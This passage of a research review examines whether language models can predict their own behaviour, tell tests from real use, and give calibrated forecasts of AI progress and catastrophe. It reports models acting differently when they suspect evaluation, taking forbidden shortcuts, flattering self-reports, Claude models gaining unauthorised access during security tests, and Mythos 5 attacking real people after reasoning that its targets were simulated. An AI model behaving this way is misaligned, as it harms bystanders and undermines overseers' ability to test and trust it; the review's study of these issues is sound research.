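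Other researchers can't easily examine METR's reasoning either. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors, though METR could publish its main conclusions and say where the redactions were. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them.

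## Can models predict their own behaviour and recognise deployment?

When language models are asked how they would behave, they mostly describe how AI assistants in general behave, and they overstate how well they behave themselves. Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, can teach a model to predict simple features of its next response, but it has not yet taught models to predict reliably how they tend to behave across many situations. Models can distinguish tests from real use at rates well above chance, but if tests make up a small share of all conversations, most of the conversations a model identifies as tests may still be real.

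### The model or AI assistants in general?

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with their measured behaviour on nine evaluations, including tests of discrimination, lying under pressure and breaking rules while working as an agent. It tested six small to mid-size models, and also tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without reasoning, for twelve entries in total.

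One evaluation measures sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. A model answers a multiple-choice question correctly, the user insists on a different option, and the researchers record how often the model gives up its answer in each of 23 academic subjects. The model also predicts these rates, and its score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates across subjects. It can therefore score well by predicting which subjects it gives way in more often, even if its percentages are too low overall. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject, so its predictions did not distinguish the subjects where it would give way more often from the rest.

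A model could score well just by predicting how AI assistants usually behave, so Blandfort and Pawar also asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" as a control. If a model has self-knowledge, it should predict its own behaviour better when the questions are about itself. The table gives average correlations with the tested model's behaviour.

| Information given | Source of the prediction | Correlation |
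|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | +0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model, about itself | +0.19 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | A separate model acting as analyst | +0.28 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about itself | +0.24 |
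| The exact test questions | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| The exact test questions | Average of other models' answers about themselves | +0.35 |
| None | Average measured behaviour of other models | +0.53 |

More information improved predictions, but asking about the model itself did not. When the exact questions were shown, the difference between +0.24 and +0.28 was within the margin of error. A model's own record also helped an outside analyst more than it helped the model.

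The figure of +0.35 exaggerates how well other models' answers do, because averaging removes noise. If each of $k$ equally variable predictions correlates at $\rho$ with a target and at $s$ with the others, their average correlates with the target at

$$r_{\text{average}}=\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,s}}$$

Averaging ten predictions with $\rho=0.25$ and $s=0.45$ would give a correlation of 0.35, even if none of them were better than the model's own. A fairer comparison scores each model's answers separately against every model's behaviour. The answers correlated at +0.27 with the behaviour of the model that gave them and at +0.25 with the behaviour of other models. This advantage of 0.02 is very small, and answers about AI agents in general showed a similar one.

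Naming the model shifted its predictions towards a more favourable answer. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, predictions from a description were 15 percentage points lower when the question was about the model itself. On a knowledge test, where a high rate is good, naming the model raised the predictions.

Larger models were not clearly better at predicting their own behaviour from a description. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the correlation between predicted and actual behaviour was only 0.02 higher for frontier models than for smaller ones (95% confidence interval −0.12 to +0.17), so a modest improvement remains possible.

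Cue theory has a natural reading of these results. The models seem to put the question "what would I do?" into the reference class of AI assistants. Pretraining text describes many assistants but can say little about the particular model that the training will produce, so this is the class a model can learn most about. Using it works well where assistants behave alike and badly where they differ. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the reliably measurable variation in behaviour is specific to one model:

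$$\text{model-specific share}=1-\left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

Here $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between a model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and $c$ is the highest correlation possible given measurement noise. The share was about 4% for the knowledge test, since the same subjects are hard for different models. It reached 97% on evaluations where the model plays an airline's customer-service agent and a customer keeps demanding something the rules forbid.

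The airline evaluations are thus the best place to look for self-knowledge, but they do not clearly show any. A model's predictions about itself correlated better with its behaviour than its predictions about AI agents in general, both for how often it would break the rules (+0.11 against −0.09) and for how often it would hand the customer over to a human (+0.22 against +0.02). However, the other models' averaged answers did about as well as the model's predictions about itself (+0.24 for rule-breaking and +0.21 for handovers), and each correlation is based on only seven conditions.

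### Other reasons for a generic answer

Besides a broad reference class, another possible explanation is that post-training may teach models to deny that they would do anything harmful, regardless of what they can predict. On PropensityBench, which tests whether agents under pressure use a forbidden tool, models constantly denied it when asked about any named model, but gave graded answers that carried some information when asked about agents in general. Models also did better when they had to choose which of two situations was more likely to produce a behaviour (+0.22, from descriptions alone), perhaps because they didn't have to admit how often it would happen.

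Blandfort and Pawar tried to get around denial with a technique from survey research. The model reports only how many behaviours on a list it would show, so no single answer reveals whether it would show the sensitive one. In a preliminary test on the smaller models, the resulting predictions had an average correlation of 0.00 with behaviour. This counts against the idea that models accurately know how they would behave but decline to say so, although the study can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

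Some of the tasks are also hard for anyone to forecast. In the agentic evaluations, even the "exact questions" show only how an interaction begins, and the model's behaviour may depend on what a simulated customer says twenty messages later.

Models' stated beliefs can match their decisions, so a general disconnect between the two doesn't explain the weak results. In Smolin and Wilder (2026), *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, models gave probabilities and made decisions about cases that didn't concern the models themselves, such as whether a patient has chronic kidney disease and should be tested for it. For the most capable models, a single inferred degree of belief per case predicted both kinds of answer well, ranking pairs of responses correctly 80% to 95% of the time. Such a model's estimate that a patient is ill is therefore a good guide to whether it will recommend a test for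 that patient. Smolin and Wilder didn't ask models to estimate how often they recommend tests, which would be a prediction about their own behaviour.

### Evidence for privileged access

The best evidence that models can have information about themselves that others can't get comes from much simpler predictions. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) asked models to predict properties of their own response to a hypothetical prompt, such as the second letter of their continuation of a list of animals, or whether the next number they gave in a sequence would be even. The models had to answer without first reasoning in writing. The researchers then ran each model on the prompt to check its prediction.

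Without training for this task, models predicted their own behaviour about as accurately as if they had always guessed the most common response. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of prompt that weren't in those examples. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

To test whether this was more than learning from the examples, Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the same record of the first model's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour more accurately than Llama did (49.4% against 36.6%). More training data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

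Self-prediction was also better calibrated. Suppose a model continues a list of animals with "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A calibrated prediction of the word's second letter would be "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%. On a task of this kind, the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual distributions fell from 23.0 points to 8.7 after training on its own behaviour. GPT-4o, trained to predict Llama, had a gap of 21.3. The training examples contained only each model's most likely response, so the models must have got information about how likely the alternatives were from elsewhere.

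Binder and colleagues suggest that a model simulates its own response internally and then computes the requested property. In cue theory, the model would have direct access to the answer, like the student who remembers the population of Bonn and needs no cue. If so, this would explain why the other model failed, since it would have to reproduce Llama's habits from examples, while Llama could simulate its own response.

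Simulation would also explain the limits of self-prediction. When the response was long, models did no better than always guessing the most common response. This happened when they predicted the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character. They also had no advantage over other models in predicting their own sycophancy. Llama predicted whether it would change its answer with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted this about Llama with 76.5% accuracy. Training models on self-prediction did not consistently improve their performance on less similar tests of self-knowledge.

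Two other studies support some form of self-knowledge. *Tell me about yourself* (Betley et al., 2025) argues that models are aware of behaviours they learned in training. *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models* (Lindsey, 2025) reports introspection on internal states, which is stronger in more capable models. Both findings are consistent with the weak correlations on the nine evaluations. A strong, consistent habit is a single fact to report, and an internal state is present while the model answers. But to predict whether it gives way to users more often on law than on chemistry, a model has to summarise many responses that it isn't producing at the time.

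Blandfort and Pawar tested this distinction by giving four newer models training similar to Binder's. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting its response to a single prompt rose from 46% to 74%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour across situations went from 0.18 to 0.19.

This is a serious limit for unprecedented situations. A model can simulate its response only if someone can write down the prompt, and Binder and colleagues point out that a researcher could then simply run the model on it. If nobody can specify the situation that well, the model has to rely on a reference class.

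### Training that moves its own target

Developers could instead train a model directly on its rates of behaviour, but training that changes the model's description of its behaviour tends to change the behaviour too, because the same weights produce both.

Suppose a model answers yes to 60% of some kind of question, and its developer trains it to report "60". The training happens to make it agree more readily, and it now answers yes 64% of the time, so the report is already out of date. The developer can measure the behaviour again and retrain the original model on the new figure:

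$$M_{k+1}=\text{finetune}\bigl(M_0,\ \text{behaviour}(M_k)\bigr)$$

$M_0$ is the original model and $M_k$ is the model after $k$ rounds. The model's report becomes accurate only at a fixed point, where another round leaves its behaviour unchanged. If teaching the model the figure $r$ made it answer yes $40+0.4r$ per cent of the time, a rate of 60 per cent would rise to 64, then 65.6, and settle near 66.7. If the figure had a stronger effect on the model's answers, the rate might never settle.

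Blandfort and Pawar ran one round on four models, using a measure of how readily they answer yes. All four then predicted their own behaviour better than before, but their behaviour had also changed, by 0.04 in DeepSeek-V4-Flash and by 0.27 in Llama 3.3. Afterwards, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions correlated more strongly with its old behaviour (0.95) than with its new behaviour (0.85). Llama's predictions fitted its new behaviour better, so predictions don't lag behind behaviour in every model.

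Training can also make a model easier to predict without giving it self-knowledge. On the discrimination evaluation, the correlation between Gemma 4 31B's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.41 after training. But the average behaviour of other models also became a better predictor of Gemma's behaviour, by 0.12, because Gemma had become more typical. Only the remaining 0.29 could reflect better self-knowledge. The training produced no consistent gain on knowledge or sycophancy.

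Binder and colleagues found that a model's simple self-predictions can adjust when its behaviour changes. They took a GPT-4o model already trained to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about itself in the new training data. It then predicted its new behaviour with 35.4% accuracy and its old behaviour with 21.7%. Predictions adjust in this way when the model computes them afresh instead of recalling a memorised rate.

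### Telling tests from real use

A model's measured behaviour may depend on whether it takes the situation to be a test. Blandfort and Pawar used public evaluations and acknowledge that their controls can't detect this effect. A model may therefore also need to recognise when it is deployed to predict how it will behave in deployment.

Models can often tell when they are being evaluated. In *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) had nine leading models classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. According to Li and colleagues, the best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. On their own newer collection, Li and colleagues measured AUROCs from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. Chow (2026), in *Like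 US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

These figures measure discrimination, so they don't show that a model is usually right when it calls something a test. Li and colleagues chose AUROC partly because a question that mentions evaluation may make a model more suspicious of everything, and a uniform increase in suspicion doesn't change the ranking on which AUROC is based.

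In one experiment, six models classified real conversations that the same six models had produced, mostly while helping people with code. About half of the yes-or-no verdicts were "evaluation", although none of the conversations was a test. On a selection of actual tests, three frontier models gave that verdict more than 83% of the time on average. These figures are shares of verdicts across differently worded questions, not percentages that a model stated, so they don't measure calibration in the usual sense. They suggest that models asked this question classify far too many conversations as tests.

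Part of the error came from differences between the models that wrote the conversations, which should be irrelevant. Every judge found conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like, and which model wrote a real conversation explained 11% of the variation in verdicts. Replacing up to the last nine messages with new ones didn't remove the effect. The judges were apparently responding to the assistant's style, which differs between models whether or not they are being tested.

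### What is a suspicion worth?

A model may mention that it might be in a test without believing that it is. A model that did this in every conversation would do it in 100% of tests, even if it could not recognise any of them. How informative these mentions are depends on how often they also occur during real use.

Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 use a stricter measure than whether the model raises the possibility that it is being tested. Researchers use tools to read the model's internal states, and a judge decides whether awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

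Bayes' theorem gives the chance that a suspicion is right. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model flags 96% of tests and 5% of real conversations, and that 1% of all conversations are tests. Of 10,000 conversations, 100 are tests, and the model flags 96 of them. The other 9,900 are real, and it flags 495 of those. So 96 of its 591 flags are correct:

$$P(\text{test}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{0.96\times 0.01}{0.96\times 0.01+0.05\times 0.99}\approx 0.16$$

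The flag raises the chance that a conversation is a test from 1% to 16%, but about five in six flagged conversations are still real. An unflagged conversation is almost certainly real, since only four of the 9,409 unflagged conversations are tests.

The answer depends heavily on the two assumptions about real use, so the table varies them and keeps the 96% fixed. A rate of 50% is close to the share of real conversations that received an "evaluation" verdict in the experiment by Li and colleagues.

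| Share of conversations that are tests | Chance a flag is right, if 5% of real conversations are flagged | Chance a flag is right, if 50% are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 2% |
| 10% | 68% | 18% |
| 50% | 95% | 66% |

A good calibration score on a balanced collection would therefore not carry over to ordinary use. In Li and colleagues' collection, 55% of the transcripts were tests. If a judge is calibrated on that collection and gives a transcript a 90% chance of being a test, the same evidence justifies only about 7% where 1% of conversations are tests. This is the mildest kind of novelty, because the cases are familiar and only their mixture is new, but a model needs to know the new mixture to correct for it. The models in Laubrock's authorship study used a base rate poorly even when they were told it.

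A model also has little chance to learn the right rate from experience, because all its training took place before its release. Many post-training tasks are exercises that a program or a person scores, so a model that formed its expectations there should classify most conversations as exercises. This may explain some of the excess suspicion, though nobody has tested it.

### Why the cues stop working

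A model that knew how common tests are would still have to keep relearning what they look like. Tests built from realistic work have made artificial wording a weaker sign of a test. Real use also now looks more like testing, because a growing share of requests comes from other software. Li and colleagues dropped a question that Needham's team had used because it assumed that a real interaction always involves a human user, which would rule out real uses such as automated email sorting.

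In the earlier formula for the calibration gap, these changes lower each cue's ecological validity $e$ but leave its learned validity $v$ unchanged. Suppose half of all conversations are tests, and a cue appears in 80% of tests and 10% of real conversations. Then 89% of conversations with the cue are tests. If test designers cut its frequency in tests to 20%, and automated use raises its frequency in real conversations to 20%, only half of the conversations with the cue are tests, and it no longer helps to identify them. A model that is still 89% confident that a conversation with the cue is a test is overconfident by 39 points.

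The model gets no feedback that would reveal the change, because nobody tells it after a conversation whether the conversation was real. Training it on such labels would teach it the cues of the current tests. Newer models are better at telling tests from real conversations in existing collections, but this is weak evidence about how well they would recognise tests that evaluators design in response.

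An explicit statement that a model is in a simulation can also be false. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security evaluations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Such messages are normally true, so believing this one was consistent with good calibration, but acting on it was still dangerous. If a model is 99% sure that it is in a simulation and does something seriously harmful in 1,000 such situations, it should expect to harm real people about ten times.

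### From suspicion to behaviour

A model's behaviour doesn't necessarily change when it recognises that it is being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, whereas models that behave well because they are being tested would be expected to do better. The gap was largest in the models that most often stated the wrong purpose for the test. Telling a model that it was being evaluated had no significant effect, but telling it the correct objective and telling it an incorrect one moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions.

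An informal experiment on a newer model seems to contradict this. In peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of one task designed to tempt it. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from one change to one environment. It may also be compatible with the findings of Hsu and Arnesen, because the added line reveals the test and, by mentioning behaviour, hints at what it measures.

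If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, a forecast of its behaviour has to account for how often it will suspect one. Suppose Fable's two rates held generally, so that it took shortcuts in 7% of the conversations it suspected were behavioural tests and 34% of the rest. A version that suspected a test in half of its real conversations would take shortcuts in about 20% of them, and a version that never suspected one would do so in 34%. If either version predicted its own behaviour from an evaluation it always recognised, it would predict 7%, which is too low.

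Correctly judging that a situation is real may not be enough to prevent harm either. In July 2026, during a security evaluation at the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted to attack real people who had no part in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It may have been overconfident in weak cues, or it may have favoured the conclusion that allowed it to continue. The second explanation has some support, because Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that doing so would harm real people.

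## Can confidence about unprecedented AI risks be calibrated?

Nobody can yet check a forecast of an AI catastrophe against the outcome, so the nearest evidence comes from forecasts about AI that have already resolved. Most of those underestimated progress, but they are weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe. Neither probability theory nor consistency tests can show that a single forecast is right before its outcome is known.

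### People's forecasts of AI progress

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events. So far, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group gave to four results that AI later achieved.

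| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would give about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. But faster AI progress makes all four more likely, so they aren't independent. If they always came together, the chance could be as high as the smallest figure in each column, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The table is therefore much weaker evidence of bad calibration than four independent surprises would be.

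Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Experts were too optimistic about green technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts may simply expect fast progress in their own fields, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen.

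Todd (2026) reviewed the previous 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that later forecasts of AI progress were also mostly too low. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In August 2025, Todd predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

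Todd's explanation fits cue theory. In early 2025 it was unclear whether AI would continue on the faster trend that began in 2024 or return to the earlier, slower one, and many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the two. Each trend is a reference class, and Todd gave too much weight to the older one.

Some forecasts were accurate or too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, close to the actual score of 40.7%. The same forecasters expected 62% on a cybersecurity test where models reached 82%. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put actual progress at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, and later at about 75%.

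Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. The largest errors were about AI's performance on tests, whereas a catastrophe would be an effect on the world.

### Language models as forecasters

Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four models 150 questions from forecasting sites, 25 on each of six subjects. On technology questions, expected calibration error ranged from 0.23 for GPT-5 to 0.47 for GPT-4.1. GPT-5's error on geopolitics questions was 0.09. They don't report results for AI questions alone.

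These figures are very uncertain. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who answers 25 questions at about 70% confidence, sorted into five bins of five, would have an ECE of about 0.17 by chance. The scoring also looks faulty. GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitics questions right but had a Brier score of 0.40. A model with that accuracy that is at least 50% confident in each answer can't have a Brier score above 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34. Perhaps the scoring sometimes treated a "no" with 85% confidence as an 85% chance of "yes".

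Consulting several models may not help much. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error on each question was the stated probability minus the outcome, coded 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The models' errors correlated at 0.77 on average. If $k$ forecasters have equally variable errors with correlation $r$, averaging their forecasts leaves this share of the variance:

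$$\frac{1+(k-1)\,r}{k}$$

For three models with a correlation of 0.77, the share is 85%, so averaging removes only 15% of the variance.

Spiro concludes that the three models behave like "a single oracle with noise". The correlation between their errors doesn't establish this on its own, because every forecaster's error is measured against the same outcome. If two people forecast coin tosses by each choosing 40% or 60% at random, their errors correlate at 0.96 even though they share no information or bias. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 points, which is better evidence of a common fault.

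A similar tendency appears in newer models. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) described 60 situations, such as someone taking an exam, to 16 models and asked for the probability of success and, separately, the probability of failure. The two should add up to 100%, but for 14 models the total was 4 to 17 points too high on average. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was 5 and 8 points too low.

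Cho and Koshiyama call a positive score optimism. But their score, rearranged, is

$$\text{skew} = P(\text{success}) + P(\text{failure}) - 100$$

and it treats success and failure alike. A model that gives success 70% and failure 40% scores +10, and so does a model that gives success 40% and failure 70%. The results therefore don't show that models are optimistic. They do show that most models overrate whichever outcome the question names, which matters for anyone who asks about extinction instead of survival.

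### How leaked answers spoil a test

A test of forecasting is fair only if the model can't have seen the answers. Spiro used models from 2025 on questions that had resolved as early as 2019, so some outcomes were probably in the training data. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as likely leaks because all three models had answered them correctly with more than 95% confidence. Without those questions, the best model's Brier score worsened from 0.161 to 0.212, and the other two models scored 0.242 and 0.248, barely better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

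This correction may go too far. The filter removes only questions that the models answered correctly, and some of those were simply easy. The Metaculus crowd's score went from 0.084 to 0.100 when Spiro removed these questions, which implies that the crowd scored about 0.04 on them. But the filter misses any question whose answer only one or two of the models had seen.

Answers can also leak through a search engine. When Karkar and Chopra repeated their test with news articles, they asked for articles published before each question, but the search still returned some later ones, which they had to remove. *AI forecasting in 2026* argues that, because of such leaks, tests on resolved questions can't establish that models match superforecasters. It adds that professional forecasters still lead individual AI systems on a leaderboard run by Metaculus.

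### Predicting the results of AI research

New experiments avoid most of this problem because their results are unpublished. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had three models propose and carry out changes to machine-learning programs. Five models then predicted how each of 269 changes had affected the program's score. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, predicting the right direction for 82% of the changes. The squared correlation between its predictions and the results, $R^2$, was 0.49.

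This seems to be an improvement. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) found that leading models without special training did no better than guessing at which of two research ideas would work better. But the tasks were different, so the results aren't directly comparable.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. When the actual change was one unit, Opus 5.5 had predicted 0.61 units on average. But any forecaster with imperfect information will fall short on the most extreme results. Calibration depends on the reverse relation, which is how large the actual change is, on average, when the model predicts one unit. The two slopes multiply to $R^2$, so

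$$\text{slope of actual on predicted} = \frac{R^2}{\text{slope of predicted on actual}} = \frac{0.49}{0.61} \approx 0.80$$

For one model, a predicted change of one unit went with an actual change of about 0.80 units. For the other four, the actual change was 0.62 to 0.72 units. By this measure, all five models predicted changes that were too large for the information they had.

Feedback helps models forecast results, as cue theory would predict. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) reports that giving models records of past experiments raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual results by 0.27 for new experiments in the same setting. The records also helped in other settings.

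Forecasts of whole scientific advances look much worse. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) asked six models whether particular advances would happen by a given date. The models were right 45% to 53% of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. However, the four models that allow a comparison did about as badly on advances published before their training data ended as on later ones. The way the questions were written may therefore explain more of the failure than an inability to forecast.

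The six models also predicted that advances would come later than they did, by 5 to 36 months on average. But the set includes only advances that had appeared by March 2026, so it leaves out those that took longer. A forecaster with realistic dates for all the advances scientists might make would therefore look too slow on this set.

### From resolved forecasts to catastrophe

In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100. So nobody can settle the disagreement about catastrophic risk by siding with the people who have the better record. Forecasting skill could still be useful for judging long-term risks, since 38 questions measure it only roughly.

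The record on AI progress also bears on only part of the question. One can write the risk as

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{powerful AI}) \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{powerful AI})$$

if only powerful AI could cause the catastrophe. Suppose someone put the first factor at 20% and the second at 5%, for a risk of 1%. If they learn that they underestimated AI progress and raise the first factor to 90%, the risk rises to 4.5%. It can't exceed 5% unless they also revise the second factor, and benchmark scores say much less about that.

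Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted under human direction. They note that AGI is a one-time event, so no forecast of its arrival has resolved. Someone who is well calibrated on next year's benchmark scores may still be badly calibrated on AGI. There is also no record showing whether AI researchers' knowledge of the subject matters more here than superforecasters' skill at forecasting. The argument applies even more strongly to forecasts of a catastrophe that might follow AGI.

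Sarma and colleagues add that forecasts can change what they predict. Suppose a 20% forecast of catastrophe is correct if nobody reacts, but it leads governments to take precautions that cut the risk to 5%. Even if someone could rerun history many times to score the forecast, it would look much too high, although it was accurate for a world without precautions. Such a forecast can be scored only if the forecaster specifies the response it assumes.

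### What models answer when asked about extinction

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. When AI researchers answered the same question in a 2023 survey, their median answer was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

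The 241 models' answers agree, but they are not independent opinions. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to experts, surveys, forecasters or similar sources, and Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect an average of what people have written. Training data can include published guesses about a future catastrophe, though not its outcome. In cue theory's terms, the models may be using what people write about the risk as a cue, and nobody knows that cue's validity.

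More expensive models gave higher estimates, from 7.0% for a typical model at the lowest prices to 13.2% for one at the highest. If price tracks capability, this might mean that more capable models estimate the danger more accurately. It might also mean that they learned more from writing by people who worry about AI. Letting the models reason for longer hardly changed their best estimates, though it raised the upper ends of the ranges they gave.

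The answers were moderately stable when Kauk repeated the question. Consistent differences between models and settings accounted for 54% of the variation in single answers and 85% of the variation in five-run averages. But Kauk used only one English wording, so these results can't show whether a different wording would change the answers. Kauk suggests varying it in future work. There seems to be no sound study of how much models' extinction estimates depend on wording.

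There are good reasons to expect models' estimates of AI risk to be inconsistent and to depend on how they are requested. In Cho and Koshiyama's test, GPT-5.4's probabilities for success and failure added up to 110% on average. A 10-point excess would be as large as the typical extinction estimate, although it might be smaller for unlikely outcomes. The format of the request matters even when arithmetic gives the right answer. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) asked models for several estimates on problems about updating a base rate. Asking them to weight the estimates raised the average error by 2.75 points.

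People's answers also vary with the question and with who answers it. In the survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, but their median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5% for extinction or severe disempowerment, three times the researchers' mean. But the audience had chosen to attend, answered a slightly different question more than two years later, and picked from ranges instead of giving a number, so the comparison can't show how much the wording contributed.

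### Which cases should count?

Anyone who wants to base the probability of catastrophe on past frequencies has to choose which cases to count. Suppose $n$ years have passed without a catastrophe. If every yearly rate seemed equally plausible at the start and the rate never changes, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the next $m$ years is

$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

There are 74 years from 2027 to 2100. The answer depends almost entirely on when one starts counting.

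| Start of the count | Years without a catastrophe | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Release of ChatGPT in 2022 | 4 | 94% |
| Beginning of AI research in 1956 | 70 | 51% |
| Origin of the human species | about 300,000 | 0.02% |

None of these is a serious estimate, but every row uses the same arithmetic, which gives no reason to prefer one starting point over another. More careful comparisons have the same problem, which is why Freitas-Groff's estimates differed by a factor of more than 1,000.

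The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that this reference class problem affects people who derive probabilities from symmetry, evidence or physical tendencies as well as those who define probability as a frequency, because they too must decide how to describe the case. He proposed treating all probabilities as conditional, so that the chance of catastrophe is always the chance given some description of the situation. On this view, the figures of 51% and 0.02% don't contradict each other because they are based on different descriptions, but someone deciding what to do still has to choose between them.

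### Two theorems about calibration

In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid proved that coherent forecasters must expect to be well calibrated. Coherent here means that their probabilities obey the rules of probability and that they update them on each outcome as it arrives. Let $p_i$ be the forecaster's probability for event $i$ given all earlier outcomes, and let $Y_i$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Then

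$$P\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-p_i)\to 0\right)=1$$

The forecaster is certain that the average error will shrink to zero. This also holds for any growing group of events that the forecaster picks before seeing the outcomes, such as all days given a 70% chance of rain. The proof works because the forecaster expects each error to be zero on average, whatever happened before, so errors can't keep accumulating in one direction.

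However, the $P$ in this formula is the forecaster's own probability. Someone who is convinced that a fair coin lands heads 90% of the time, whatever the earlier tosses were, is coherent and certain of being calibrated, but their forecasts will always be 40 percentage points too high. Likewise, Dawid's theorem applies equally to someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 50%.

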